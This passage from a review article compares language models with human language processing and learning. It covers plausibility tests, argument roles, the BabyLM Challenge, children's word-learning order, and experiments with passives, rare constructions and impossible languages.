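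Asking the models directly about plausibility gave inconsistent results. When asked which of two sentences was more plausible, the tuned Mistral was right in 84% of the nanny pairs, a higher score than its own probabilities gave. Its score was only 61% when it had to rate each sentence from 1 to 7, as people had done. Falcon and MPT were at chance however the researchers phrased the question. Tuning improved the answers but worsened the probabilities in just one model, Mistral.

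### When a related word beats a possible event

In all these pairs, one sentence describes something fairly ordinary. A harder test is whether a model gives a strange but possible event a higher probability than an impossible one. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, using English and Mandarin sentences from earlier experiments on people. They also varied whether the critical word was related to the rest of the sentence.

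In one set of English sentences, "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" is followed by one of five words. A doctor is the obvious choice. A patient or a guest could also discover a cure, but only a patient is closely associated with disease. Medication and stamps can't discover anything, though medication is also associated with disease. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the possible ending a higher probability than the impossible one, across 154 sets like this one.

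| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 100% |
| doctor | medication | 98% |
| patient | medication | 79% |
| guest | stamp | 79% |
| guest | medication | 31% |

In the last row, the model scored below the 50% expected by chance. All 40 base models in the study's list of English results scored between 17% and 43% on this comparison. In Mandarin, none scored above 50%.

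Larger models did no better on this comparison. The Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, improved on every other comparison during training but never rose above chance on this one. The largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently. The frequency of the critical words also affected the results, but the statistical analysis found an effect of relatedness even after accounting for it.

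Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result with sentences in which relatedness and possibility don't conflict. One item is about baking a cake inside an oven (probable), an air fryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh, which they call inconceivable because it couldn't happen in any imaginable world. Average surprisal rose in this order in five models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families, but didn't reliably do so in a model that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text.

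People also distinguished impossible events from inconceivable ones when they sorted them into categories. But when they rated likelihood from 0 to 100, the averages were 5.0 for impossible events and 4.2 for inconceivable ones, with no detectable difference. The models' surprisals varied widely among these events. Surprisal measures what a writer is likely to say, and although nobody can bake a cake in a freezer or in a sigh, a writer is more likely to mention one than the other.

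The models may therefore encode more information about possibility than their probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for this information with probes much like Li and Kim's for grammaticality. They built the probes from sentence pairs in *Shades of Zero* and used them to sort new pairs, including the laptop sentences and some of the English sentences Michaelov and colleagues had used.

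In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the probes did at least as well as string probability, even on pairs designed to mislead. In smaller models the results were mixed, and probability was better at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues could also change what a model writes by pushing its representations in the direction a probe had found, which is preliminary evidence that models use this information.

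### Can context repair an implausible sentence?

"The girl had a little beak" sounds odd unless it follows a sentence like "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". Kauf and colleagues (2024) tested six models, base and tuned, on 100 items of this kind from an earlier experiment in which people had judged whether such sentences made sense. Each model gave the key word, such as "beak", a higher probability after the explanatory sentence than with no context in 93% to 95% of items. The probability was also higher than after a sentence that didn't explain the word, such as one about a cute child, in 90% to 99% of items. The pattern across conditions closely resembled people's judgements.

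In the second comparison, success fell to between 76% and 84% when the probability of the whole sentence was used instead of that of the critical word. After "beak", the sentence continues "and a bright yellow tail". Once a model has processed "beak", it quickly adjusts to the strange situation, so the tail may not be very surprising even if nobody mentioned a costume. The probability of the critical word is therefore the better measure here.

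However, the sentence about the costume contains the word "canary", unlike the one about the cute child. That word alone might make "beak" more probable, which would be the same reliance on related words that Michaelov and colleagues found. A sentence about a girl who fed a canary would be a better control, because it includes the word but gives the girl no reason to have a beak.

People also adjust to the purpose of a conversation. If the context suggests that the speaker has something informative to say, an otherwise unlikely word becomes less surprising. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) tested whether models do the same. The models passed versions of Kauf and colleagues' plausibility tests with and without context, though context helped some models more than others. Human experiments have found a reversal in which the unlikely word becomes the expected one, but the models' surprisal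 didn't show it at the critical word or at the words after it. Context therefore makes implausible sentences more probable for models, but its effect is less flexible than in people.

### Who did what to whom, in models and brains

People's considered judgements may also be the wrong comparison for a model's next-word probabilities, because people's first expectations are cruder than those judgements. Researchers can measure these first expectations with the N400, a change in scalp voltage about 400 milliseconds after a word. The change is larger when the word is less expected.

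*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) tests language models on sentences from N400 experiments. In one pair, a restaurant owner forgets "which customer the waitress served" or "which waitress the customer served". The second is odd, but the N400 at "served" is about the same in both. The N400 does differ when one of the nouns changes, as in "which illustrator the author had hired" and "which readers the author had hired". People seem to use the meanings of the nouns immediately and their roles a little later.

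Similarly, in versions of GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa, swapping the roles changed the verb's surprisal less than replacing a noun did, and in the smallest GPT-2 the swap had no effect. On this evidence alone, a model that misses a role swap would be behaving like a person in the first half second.

The models differ from people on a third kind of pair. "The hearty meal was devouring" gets the roles wrong, as the waitress sentence does, and people's N400 again doesn't differ between it and "The hearty meal was devoured". Yet this contrast had the largest effect on surprisal in every model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models rely on particular words and verb forms, while people apply the same general notion of roles to both kinds of sentence.

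Two further studies compare models' internal representations of whole sentences instead of probabilities. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that people's judgements of how similar two sentences are depended on whether the roles matched, while the similarity of the models' representations followed syntax.

For *When word order matters*, an *eLife* study that also used brain scans, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) wrote 108 sentences. Some used nearly the same words but swapped the roles of participants, such as a cameraman and a director. A group of 502 people rated these swapped pairs, on average, as less similar than the language models' representations of them were. Among sentences with largely the same vocabulary, the models' similarities correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings, compared with 0.44 for a method that ignored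 word order and 0.70 for one that represented each role separately.

The three methods ranked in the same order when tested against scans of 30 other people, but all the correlations were close to zero or negative. The correlation was −0.05 for the language models and 0.07 for the method with separate roles. The ratings are therefore stronger evidence than the scans that the models' representations give too little weight to roles. Language models may still be able to work out who did what to whom. The method with separate roles required labels for the agent and patient in every sentence, and Fodor and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce them.

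## How much language do models and people need, and in what order do they learn it?

Most of the models in these comparisons learned from far more text than anyone could hear or read. Oh and Linzen estimate that a typical English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by age 12. Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, 150,000 times as many. The 15 trillion probably counts word pieces, in which case the ratio is somewhat over 100,000. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, cite an estimate that children hear about 13,000 words a day. At that rate, a child would need about three million years to hear 15 trillion.

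Twelve years is too long an estimate of the time children need to learn grammar. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that several studies suggest children process sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after about 50 million words. A child who hears 13,000 words a day would have heard only 24 million by that age.

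Children and models also learn from different kinds of input. Children hear speech, mostly in short sentences. Sentences in the North American part of CHILDES, a collection of transcribed conversations with young children, average 4.5 tokens, compared with 15.1 in the books and Wikipedia articles that Chang and Bergen used to train their models. Adults point at things and look at them while they talk, and by the age of two children use these cues to work out what words mean. Children also talk back and get a response. A text-only model gets none of this, but it can go through the same text several times, whereas speech is gone once the child has heard it.

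The language children hear also differs from home to home. In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small models, each on 100,000 words from one of 16 children's homes. The models predicted new speech from their own child's home better than speech from other homes, by 0.77 bits per word. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the model's training text, which can include names and household terms. On a test of grammatical minimal pairs, the differences between homes were small compared with the random variation between training runs. But 100,000 words is only about a week of speech, and differences in grammar might take longer to show.

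### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a human-sized amount of language. Teams train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The standard 100-million-word collection for 2025 was 29% CHILDES, and most of the rest was children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia. Teams may also assemble their own collections. In the first two years they could repeat the text as often as they liked, but since 2025 they may train a model on at most ten times the word limit, counting repeats.

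The best model in Bazin and colleagues' review is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. The table compares its accuracy on BLiMP's minimal pairs with GPT-2's, including the versions the organisers supplied as baselines for 2026. The 2026 scores come from *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026).

| | Words of training text | Correct on BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2026 baseline | 10 million | 65% |
| GPT-BERT, 2026 baseline | 10 million | 72% |
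| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | | about 90% |

The 2024 winner's higher score at 10 million words is probably due in part to the unlimited repetition that the rules then allowed.

Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. Bazin and colleagues likewise find that models learn much of what BLiMP tests from their first 10 million words. The small models did worse than the Llama model on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

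GPT-BERT's main innovation was to train one model both to predict the next word, like GPT-2, and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, like BERT. In 2025, the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word track focused on hiding the words that its model predicted least accurately. The most popular idea that year was to control the order of the training text, for example from simple to complex. Hand-chosen orders have not reliably helped, but using the model's own errors to guide training has. With 100 million words, the best 2025 entry averaged 58.4 on the language tasks, below the 63.0 of the best version of GPT-BERT.

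GPT-2 scores well below the best designs on BLiMP, even though it resembles a listener more closely than they do. Like a person hearing a sentence, it works from beginning to end and cannot use the words that come after a gap to fill it in as it goes.

By September 2026, grammar scores had moved little. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model developed autonomously by an AI research system called Qiushi Engine. On 8 September, it had the highest overall score in the 10-million-word track. The leading models listed in the paper scored between 67% and 73% on the BLiMP grammar test, about the same as the GPT-BERT baseline. On questions about everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%.

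Some recent gains come from text written by other language models. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, had a model summarise the English training data and translate it into Dutch and Chinese for the new multilingual track. The generated text, a larger model and a vocabulary of single characters together raised their score by 11 points and put them first when they submitted. Their model was trained on few words, but the model that prepared the text was presumably trained on far more than any child hears. The result is therefore better evidence about efficient training than about what a child could learn from the same number of words.

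### Do child-directed speech and images help?

The evidence in Bazin and colleagues' review is mixed on whether models benefit from the language that children hear. One might expect such a benefit if models learned as children do. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of CHILDES or of Wikipedia got the same BLiMP score. In another experiment, GPT-2 did better when trained on a mixture of mostly transcribed speech than on Wikipedia. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used no child-directed speech, and Edman and Fraser note that some child-oriented text lowers scores on standard tests.

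Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that models and children learn in different ways. They may be right, but their argument assumes that child-directed speech helps children learn grammar, which is disputed. Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little of it and still learn their language. Bazin and colleagues answer that all children learn from some kind of speech, so transcribed speech should at least be better training data than written text. But nobody knows whether children would learn grammar any worse from hearing encyclopaedia articles read aloud.

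Images have not improved small models' grammar so far. Only one team entered the 2025 track for models trained on text and pictures, and its model scored below the baselines. Those baselines did worse on language tasks than the best text-only models, but the two groups also differed in design. The organisers had supplied ready-made representations of the pictures, which may have held the models back. Training through interaction also helped little. In the winning entry of a separate track, a small model continued stories and a larger one graded the results. The small model scored 54.4 on language tasks, compared with 54.1 for the baseline.

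Images are more useful for learning what nouns refer to. In *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning through a child's egocentric input*, Vong and Lake (2025) trained models on more than 500 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three children. The models learned to match words with objects, and the results differed between children.

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 2,441 hours of video from 48 children. The model learns which words tend to occur with which sights, and is tested on choosing which of four photographs matches a word, where chance is 25%. The best version scored 81.6%, but its image-processing component had already been trained on 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. Versions that learned to process images only from the children's videos did much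 worse, though still better than chance. A child-sized amount of speech may therefore be enough to link common nouns to objects, provided the learner can already see well. Children might owe that ability to experience, evolution or both.

Only 10% of the video frames showed something the speaker was referring to, according to an automatic rating, though human checks suggested the true figure was about 16%. A model trained on only the 10% rated as matching scored 88.8%, higher than when trained on the full dataset.

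The models' progress also looked different from children's. One-year-olds recognise few of the test words, although they have already had more hours of experience than the videos contain. Over the next year their vocabulary grows very fast. The models improved from early on, but more slowly.

### Which words come first?

Chang and Bergen made the first large comparison of when models and children learn particular words. For children, they used parents' reports of which words their child says, and defined a word's age of acquisition as the age at which half of children say it. For models, they tracked each word's average surprisal during training, and counted the word as learned when its surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached. They did this for 611 words in GPT-2, BERT and two LSTMs, an older type of network.

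Word frequency alone explained between 91% and 94% of the variation in when models learned words, but about 1% of the variation for children. Children did learn frequent words earlier once the researchers accounted for other word properties, but all five properties together explained only 43% of the variation for children.

| Property of the word | Children | Models |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | earlier | much earlier |
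| More concrete | earlier | no effect |
| Shorter | earlier | later |
| Occurs in longer sentences | later | later, except in one LSTM |
| Noun rather than verb or adjective | earlier | later in GPT-2 and one LSTM, no effect in the others |

Every model's first words included "a", "and", "of" and "the". Children start with words like "ball", "daddy", "moo" and "no". They learn "if" late, although it is in the most frequent 10% of words in CHILDES. Children probably find concrete nouns easier because they can see and handle what the words refer to. The odd result for short words may arise because they tend to have more meanings, which would make them harder to predict.

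The two measures are not equivalent, because a child has to say a word and a model only has to predict it. A child may understand "if" long before saying it. The models also learned from books and Wikipedia, where "crayon" and "popsicle" are rarer than in conversation at home.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, addressed both problems in part. They trained GPT-2 on three collections, including 29 million tokens of CHILDES and the 100-million-word BabyLM text, and used nine measures of word learning. Some measures tested whether the model had learned where a word does not belong, because a model that predicted "dog" everywhere would have low surprisal for "dog" without having learned the word. The correlation with children's order of learning was never stronger than 0.31 in either direction, for any measure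 or training text. The models trained on CHILDES were no closer to children than the others, though CHILDES was also the smallest collection.

The BabyLM challenge now also scores models on how closely the order in which they learn words matches children's. An entry called MoEP did particularly well on this measure in 2025, but such results have not become the norm. According to *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the word-learning order of the GPT-2 baseline in the 2026 100-million-word track had a slight negative correlation with children's, about −0.12. The paper's own 18-layer model beat that baseline on seven of the nine measures, but its word-learning order showed no reliable correlation with children's.

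Ficarra and colleagues cite some evidence on the other side: one finding that a fully trained model's surprisal helps predict when children learn a word, and others that models trained with images can follow a more human-like course. A word's difficulty for a fully trained model may therefore contain useful information about children, even if the model learned its vocabulary in a very different order.

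### Single words, pairs and triples

The strong effect of frequency fits with how a model's predictions develop. Chang and Bergen compared a model's predictions throughout training with predictions based on simple word counts. At first the model gives every token about the same probability. Its predictions then move towards each token's overall frequency, whatever the context. Next they resemble those of a bigram model, which uses only the neighbouring words, before becoming more complex.

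During the first stage, some predictions get worse. Chang and Bergen's models chose among roughly 30,000 tokens, so random guessing gave each token a surprisal of 14.9 bits. "Lollipop" makes up less than one in 30,000 tokens of text, so its surprisal rose above 14.9 bits as the models learned how rare it is, even in sentences where "lollipop" was the correct word. Its surprisal fell only after the models began to use context.

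*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* reviews later studies that found the same sequence, from single words to pairs to triples, in models of several designs. The Pythia models' predictions match the frequencies of word pairs and triples most closely after about 2 billion tokens of training, and they predict reading times best at around the same point. That is far more language than a 12-year-old has heard. But a model's stage of learning doesn't depend only on the number of words it is trained on, since BabyLM models can learn a good deal of grammar from 10 million words. It also depends on how often training adjusts the model and how often the text repeats.

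Children also go from single words to pairs, but the resemblance is superficial. A toddler who says only "ball" can't yet say much but has picked a word that is useful in the situation, whereas a model in its single-word stage predicts "the" at every position.

### Grammar and critical periods

Researchers know much less about the order in which models and children learn grammar, partly because there are fewer data on children. In 2023, Linnea Evanson, Yair Lakretz and Jean-Rémi King trained 48 copies of GPT-2 and compared them with the speech of 54 children aged between 18 months and 6 years. The models and children both learned grammatical skills in a fairly regular order, but they shared only some stages. Even the skills that took the models longest to learn began to improve at the start of training.

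The BabyLM models of 2025 also improved gradually on one test and after a delay on another. Accuracy on BLiMP rose throughout training. The other test used invented verbs such as "veed" and compared the models' preferences among possible past tenses ("veeded", "ved", "vode") with people's. Scores on this test did not improve for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to rise. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that the models may at first memorise forms or apply a pattern too widely, and only later generalise properly.

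People who start learning a second language after early childhood usually find it harder to master, and researchers disagree about why. The brain may become less adaptable as it matures, or learning a first language may itself make the brain less able to learn another.

In 2024, Ionut Constantinescu and colleagues tested the second explanation, that learning a first language is enough to close a critical period, by training language models on one language and introducing another later. The models did not have the trouble with the later language that this explanation predicts. The researchers could produce that trouble by making the models' parameters harder to change partway through training. These results count against the idea that any statistical learner will develop a critical period, and are consistent with a biological cause in people. But they don't rule out that experience closes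 the critical period in human brains, which learn differently from these networks.

### Does the data gap disqualify models as learners?

Chomsky argued that children hear too little language to work out grammar from examples alone, and too few of the sentences that would distinguish the correct grammar from the alternatives. He concluded that they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can look like. Linguists call this the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. Some researchers say language models refute it, because the models learn grammar without such constraints. But a model trained on trillions of words can't refute an argument about learners who hear much less.

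Small models are a better test of Chomsky's claims about language learning than large ones. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first BabyLM Challenge, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though they do not yet learn in a way that people plausibly could. Bazin and colleagues argue that this does not refute Chomsky, because small models do worst on the constructions at the centre of the dispute.

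One of these is the yes/no question. To turn "The dog that can swim is barking" into a question, English speakers move "is" to the front. A learner who simply moved the first auxiliary verb would say "Can the dog that swim is barking?" Small models trained on CHILDES did not learn the correct rule, which depends on the structure of the sentence. On another test of question formation, GPT-2 scored hardly above chance, and training it on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Bazin and colleagues add that these failures don't prove Chomsky right, since a different model without built-in grammar might succeed.

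The ratio of 150,000 to one therefore matters less for ordinary grammar than it seems to, since BLiMP scores are already high at 100 million words. Much of the remaining text supplies facts, names and rare expressions, which Oh and Linzen argue give large models more knowledge than any reader has. The gap is a good reason not to treat Llama 3 as a model of a child. It is a weaker objection to BabyLM models, but these learn words in a different order from children, have trouble with questions, and may be trained on the same text ten times. The organisers of the 2024 challenge defended repetition by arguing that people can return to language they remember. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this.

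A small model can be useful in an experiment even if it doesn't learn exactly as a child does. Researchers can choose every sentence it is trained on, remove a construction from that text and test what the model still learns, which they could never do with a child.

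## How do models and people learn rare patterns, exceptions and unnatural rules?

English speakers accept "The meeting lasted one hour" and reject "One hour was lasted by the meeting", although nobody told them that the second sentence is wrong. Never having heard "lasted" used this way isn't enough to explain the rejection, because they accept "The editor was defenestrated by the writer", which most of them have never heard either. A learner has to work out which unheard sentences break a rule and which are missing by chance. Linguists call this problem Baker's Paradox, after C. L. Baker, who described it in 1979.

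Children must learn the English exceptions from the English they hear. Innate knowledge cannot fully explain how they learn them, because the exceptions differ between languages. Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, point out that speakers of Kinyarwanda can say the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt", which is unacceptable in English.

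One proposal, entrenchment, is that learners who often hear a verb in some forms and never in another gradually come to resist using it in the new form. Preemption is more specific because it requires a competing form with the same function. A child who keeps hearing "She donated the books to the library" where "She donated the library the books" would have worked just as well concludes that the second form is not available. Other linguists argue that the exceptions depend on meaning, and that the passive suits verbs whose object undergoes some change, a property they call affectedness. "Eat" therefore suits the passive better than "last", because eating an apple changes the apple, while a meeting that lasts an hour doesn't change the hour.

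These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary English because verbs with low affectedness also rarely appear in the passive. Researchers can test each explanation separately by training language models on altered English.

### Which verbs resist the passive?

Leong and Linzen first asked people to rate active and passive sentences. They chose 28 verbs, 18 of which linguists had described as resisting the passive, and wrote five active-passive pairs for each. Participants rated the sentences on a slider from 0 ("completely unacceptable") to 100 ("completely acceptable"). Of 84 participants, 60 passed a check on filler sentences. The researchers then calculated each verb's passive drop, which is how far its passive sentences scored below its active ones.

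The drop was largest for verbs of duration such as "last", at 61.9 points on average. For "emit", "radiate" and similar verbs it was only 8.4 points, about the same as the 8.9 for ordinary verbs like "push" and "drop". Linguists had apparently been wrong about the "emit" group, or at least stricter than other speakers. Verbs of similar meaning also differed. People disliked "Seventeen minutes was lasted by her speech" much more than the same sentence with "required".

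The researchers then trained five models with GPT-2's design on 100 million words of web text, roughly what a person has heard by adolescence. They measured the models' passive drop as the difference between the log probabilities of the active and passive sentences. Across verbs, its correlation with the human drop was 0.91. A model that only used sequences of up to three words had a correlation of 0.68, partly because "was lasted by" hardly ever occurs. For individual sentences, the larger models' correlation was 0.65, well below the agreement of 0.93 between two halves of the human participants.

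The correlation by verb was only 0.42 on an older set of ratings covering 475 verbs. Those ratings were noisier, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it. The 0.91 also comes from an easy version of the problem. All the verbs in Leong and Linzen's own set that passivise well are common, unlike "defenestrate", so the models had probably seen them in the passive many times.

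### Changing what the model reads

To test the effect of frequency, Leong and Linzen deleted sentences from the training text and trained new models on the rest. The original text had 1,146 passive sentences with "drop" and only four with "last". They removed passives with "drop" until the ratio of active to passive sentences was the same for both verbs, which left 18 passives with "drop". They did this for four ordinary verbs, matching each in turn to "last", "cost" and "resemble".

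In all 12 combinations, the altered verb's passive drop grew by between 2 and 4 points of log probability, while other verbs' drops stayed about the same. Frequency therefore has a causal effect on the models, but it is not enough to make "drop" behave like "last". The altered verb's passive drop reached its target's in only one combination, and there the target's had unexpectedly changed too. The raw ratios also don't predict people's judgements especially well. "Resemble" has a more lopsided ratio than "last" or "cost", yet its passive drop is smaller in both people's judgements and the models' scores.

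The next experiment tried to change a verb's meaning by changing the words it appeared with. The researchers replaced "dropped" with "lasted" in some active sentences, so that a pilot worried about a bomb "lasted it into the water". They removed an equal number of normal active sentences with "last" to keep its frequency constant, and added no passives. If models learn that a verb works well in the passive from the kinds of things its action happens to, "last" should now be more acceptable in the passive.

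Across all the verbs they treated this way, the passive drop shrank by 1.25 points when they replaced 30% of the active sentences that had an object, and by 2.53 points when they replaced 70%. The change was consistent for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last". Leong and Linzen suggest that this is because "last" usually has no object, as in "benefits that last longer". Even the 70% condition changed only 9% of the uses of "last".

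Finally, they added an invented verb that appeared only in the active, between zero and 2,000 times. In some versions it replaced the verb in sentences like "The thief robbed the jewelry store", where something is strongly affected, and in others it replaced the verb in sentences like "The property bordered the national park". GPT-4o wrote the sentences. The more of these sentences a model was trained on, the larger the passive drop became, as entrenchment predicts. However, sentences with the verb also became more probable overall. The passives probably became less probable only relative to the actives, which is a rather weak form of learning that the passive is wrong.

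If affectedness matters, a verb learned from sentences about robberies should passivise better than one learned from sentences about property boundaries. Its passive drop was instead slightly larger, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The article still presents this result as support for affectedness, and its general discussion describes the effect as going in the predicted direction. The evidence that meaning influences the models therefore comes from the swapped verbs, where the effect was consistent for two out of three.

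People, who know from experience what it is like for something to break or fall, may well rely on meaning more than these models do. Leong and Linzen leave open how much weight people give to frequency. Children also get some indirect correction, because adults often repeat a child's faulty sentence in a better form.

### Entrenchment or preemption?

Leong and Linzen describe their frequency result as entrenchment, but it would also fit preemption. An active sentence is an obvious alternative to its passive, and they mention that hearing "The meeting required two hours" might teach learners to avoid "Two hours were required by the meeting". To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare verbs that are equally common but differ in whether they have one clear alternative.

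Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, tested 120 combinations of verbs and constructions. Eighty involved dative verbs like "give" and "donate". The other 40 tested whether verbs can take an object that the subject causes to act, or whether they allow both patterns in "load hay onto the wagon" and "load the wagon with hay". For each verb, they measured how much higher the average surprisal per word was in its less usual form than in its usual one. In Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the difference was 2.41 bits for dative verbs that strongly favour one form and 0.33 bits for those that alternate freely.

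This difference correlated at 0.79 with human preferences for the 80 dative verbs. That figure doesn't cover all 120 combinations, and there were no suitable human ratings for the "load" type. The correlation also varied by model and was 0.52 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.83 for the largest Llama 2.

A further comparison used 20 verbs that have a single dominant competitor and 20 that do not, matched for overall frequency. The average difference was 2.36 bits for the first group and 0.91 bits for the second. If only the verb's overall frequency mattered, the two groups should have behaved alike. But the effect is unsurprising, because a verb counted as having a competitor only if one form made up at least 60% of its relevant uses, and any system trained to predict text will give the less common form a lower probability.

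Comparing human ratings directly with text statistics, without the models, is more useful. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with how strongly a verb's usual form dominates in text, after controlling for the verb's overall frequency. Their correlation with overall frequency, controlling for that dominance, was only 0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is decent evidence that speakers' judgements follow competition between forms more than how often they encounter the verb.

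Guo and colleagues also trained the smallest GPT-2 further on altered text. Tripling how often ten dative verbs appeared in their usual form increased the difference in surprisal by 0.73 bits, while tripling the unusual form reduced it by only 0.29 bits. They see this asymmetry as a sign of preemption, but concede that the explanation may be simpler. GPT-2's original training may already have favoured the usual form, with the extra examples reinforcing that preference.

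Experiments with people have had mixed results. According to Guo and colleagues, Ben Ambridge's group found entrenchment but not preemption in 2015, and in 2018 found both effects but could rarely separate them. In 2025, five experiments used artificial languages, which let researchers control everything the learner hears. All five supported preemption, and three showed no entrenchment. Preemption is therefore the more likely explanation for now, at least for English-like alternations between two forms.

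### Rare constructions, real and invented

Preemption explains why learners reject some sentences they have never heard, but Baker's Paradox is also about why they accept others. A good test is the rare construction in "a terrible five weeks", which puts "a" before a plural noun. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald removed every example of this construction from a human-sized training text and trained new models on the rest. The models still scored the construction higher than scrambled versions such as "a five terrible weeks", but did less well when the researchers also removed related phrases like "a few days". Models can therefore learn a rare pattern partly from more common, related phrases, without seeing any examples of it.

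Studies like this start with a construction that linguists already believe exists and test whether a model has learned it. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, object that this procedure can never reveal patterns that models have and people lack. To look for such patterns, they invented constructions. They gave GPT-4 a meaningless name, such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", with one example sentence, and asked it to pick out three more examples from six sentences. All the sentences had the same structure (all might be passives, for instance).

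GPT-4 almost always did as asked, and the name and the example hardly affected how it sorted the sentences. Dunn and Eida report 90% to 95% agreement on which sentences belong together. GPT-4 separated "All tropical cyclones are driven by high heat content waters" from a sentence about pressure for change that "is driven by the wish of women", although linguists see the same construction in both. A second experiment, which used models' internal representations instead of their answers, also found divisions that linguists do not recognise.

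The agreement figures may be less impressive than they look. For each name and type of sentence there were 100 prompts, each using six sentences drawn from a set of 100. Most pairs of sentences that appeared together in a prompt would therefore have done so only once, and a single appearance cannot produce disagreement. Unless the calculation leaves those pairs out, high agreement is almost guaranteed. GPT-4 could also have sorted the sentences by topic or length. The human side of the comparison is the introspection of linguists, so nobody knows how ordinary speakers would sort the same sentences if someone insisted that three of them were special.

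Dunn and Eida's methodological point is stronger than the claim in their title. A linguist who had sincerely proposed the Pristine Exemplar construction could have taken GPT-4's answers as confirmation. Any study that accepts a model's success as evidence for the construction its researchers had in mind runs the same risk.

### Languages that no one speaks

Models might also learn patterns that no human language has. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In their view, this makes the programs useless as theories of human language. The main experimental support was a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, in which an older type of network learned subject-verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences.

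*Mission* (Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) tested the claim by rewriting the 100-million-word BabyLM text in various unnatural ways and training small GPT-2 models on each version. It compared the models' perplexity, which expresses average surprisal as a number of choices. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. The examples in the table move whole words for simplicity, but most of the real changes moved word pieces.

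| Change to English | Example | Perplexity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| New random order for every sentence | squirrels The chased dog | highest of all |
| One fixed order for each sentence length | dog squirrels The chased | next highest |
| Fixed shuffle within groups of 3, 5 or 10 | chased The dog squirrels | higher for larger groups, close to English for 3 |
| Every other word first, then the rest | The chased dog squirrels | slightly higher |
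| Reversed order | squirrels chased dog The | slightly higher |
| Verb ending moved four words later | He clean his very messy bookshelf S | barely higher |

The unaltered or nearly unaltered control always had the lowest perplexity. In the last row, "S" stands for the marker of a singular verb, which the control placed directly after the verb. In closer tests, models predicted the marker better in the control, but they also learned to count to the right position. Kallini and colleagues think the models are biased towards information locality, the tendency of words that help predict each other to stand close together.

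Only some of these comparisons can show anything about how GPT-2 learns. Randomly shuffling text destroys information, so the result is less predictable for any learner. A fixed rule that can be undone, such as reversal, preserves the information, so a perfect predictor would reach the same perplexity on backward English as on ordinary English. Any difference must therefore come from the learner. Yet the differences were small for reversed text and displaced verb endings, both of which can be undone.

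*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (Bowers and Mitchell, 2025) takes these small differences as support for Chomsky. Bowers and Mitchell argue that the only languages that were really hard for GPT-2 either had no structure or amounted to many separate languages, with a new word order for each sentence length. Such failures are unsurprising, because every learning method must do badly on some kinds of data. They think that if a model easily learned even one impossible language, this would show that it lacks a human bias.

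Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, raises a different problem with the displaced verb endings. Linguists claim that when a rule reaches across several words, it depends on phrases rather than on counting words. They do not claim that people prefer a marker next to the verb. A proper control would therefore also place the marker at a distance, for example after the verb's object, however long the object is. "He clean his bookshelf S" and "He clean his very messy bookshelf S" would follow one natural rule. Without that control, a preference for short distances could account for the whole result.

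### Do the results hold beyond English?

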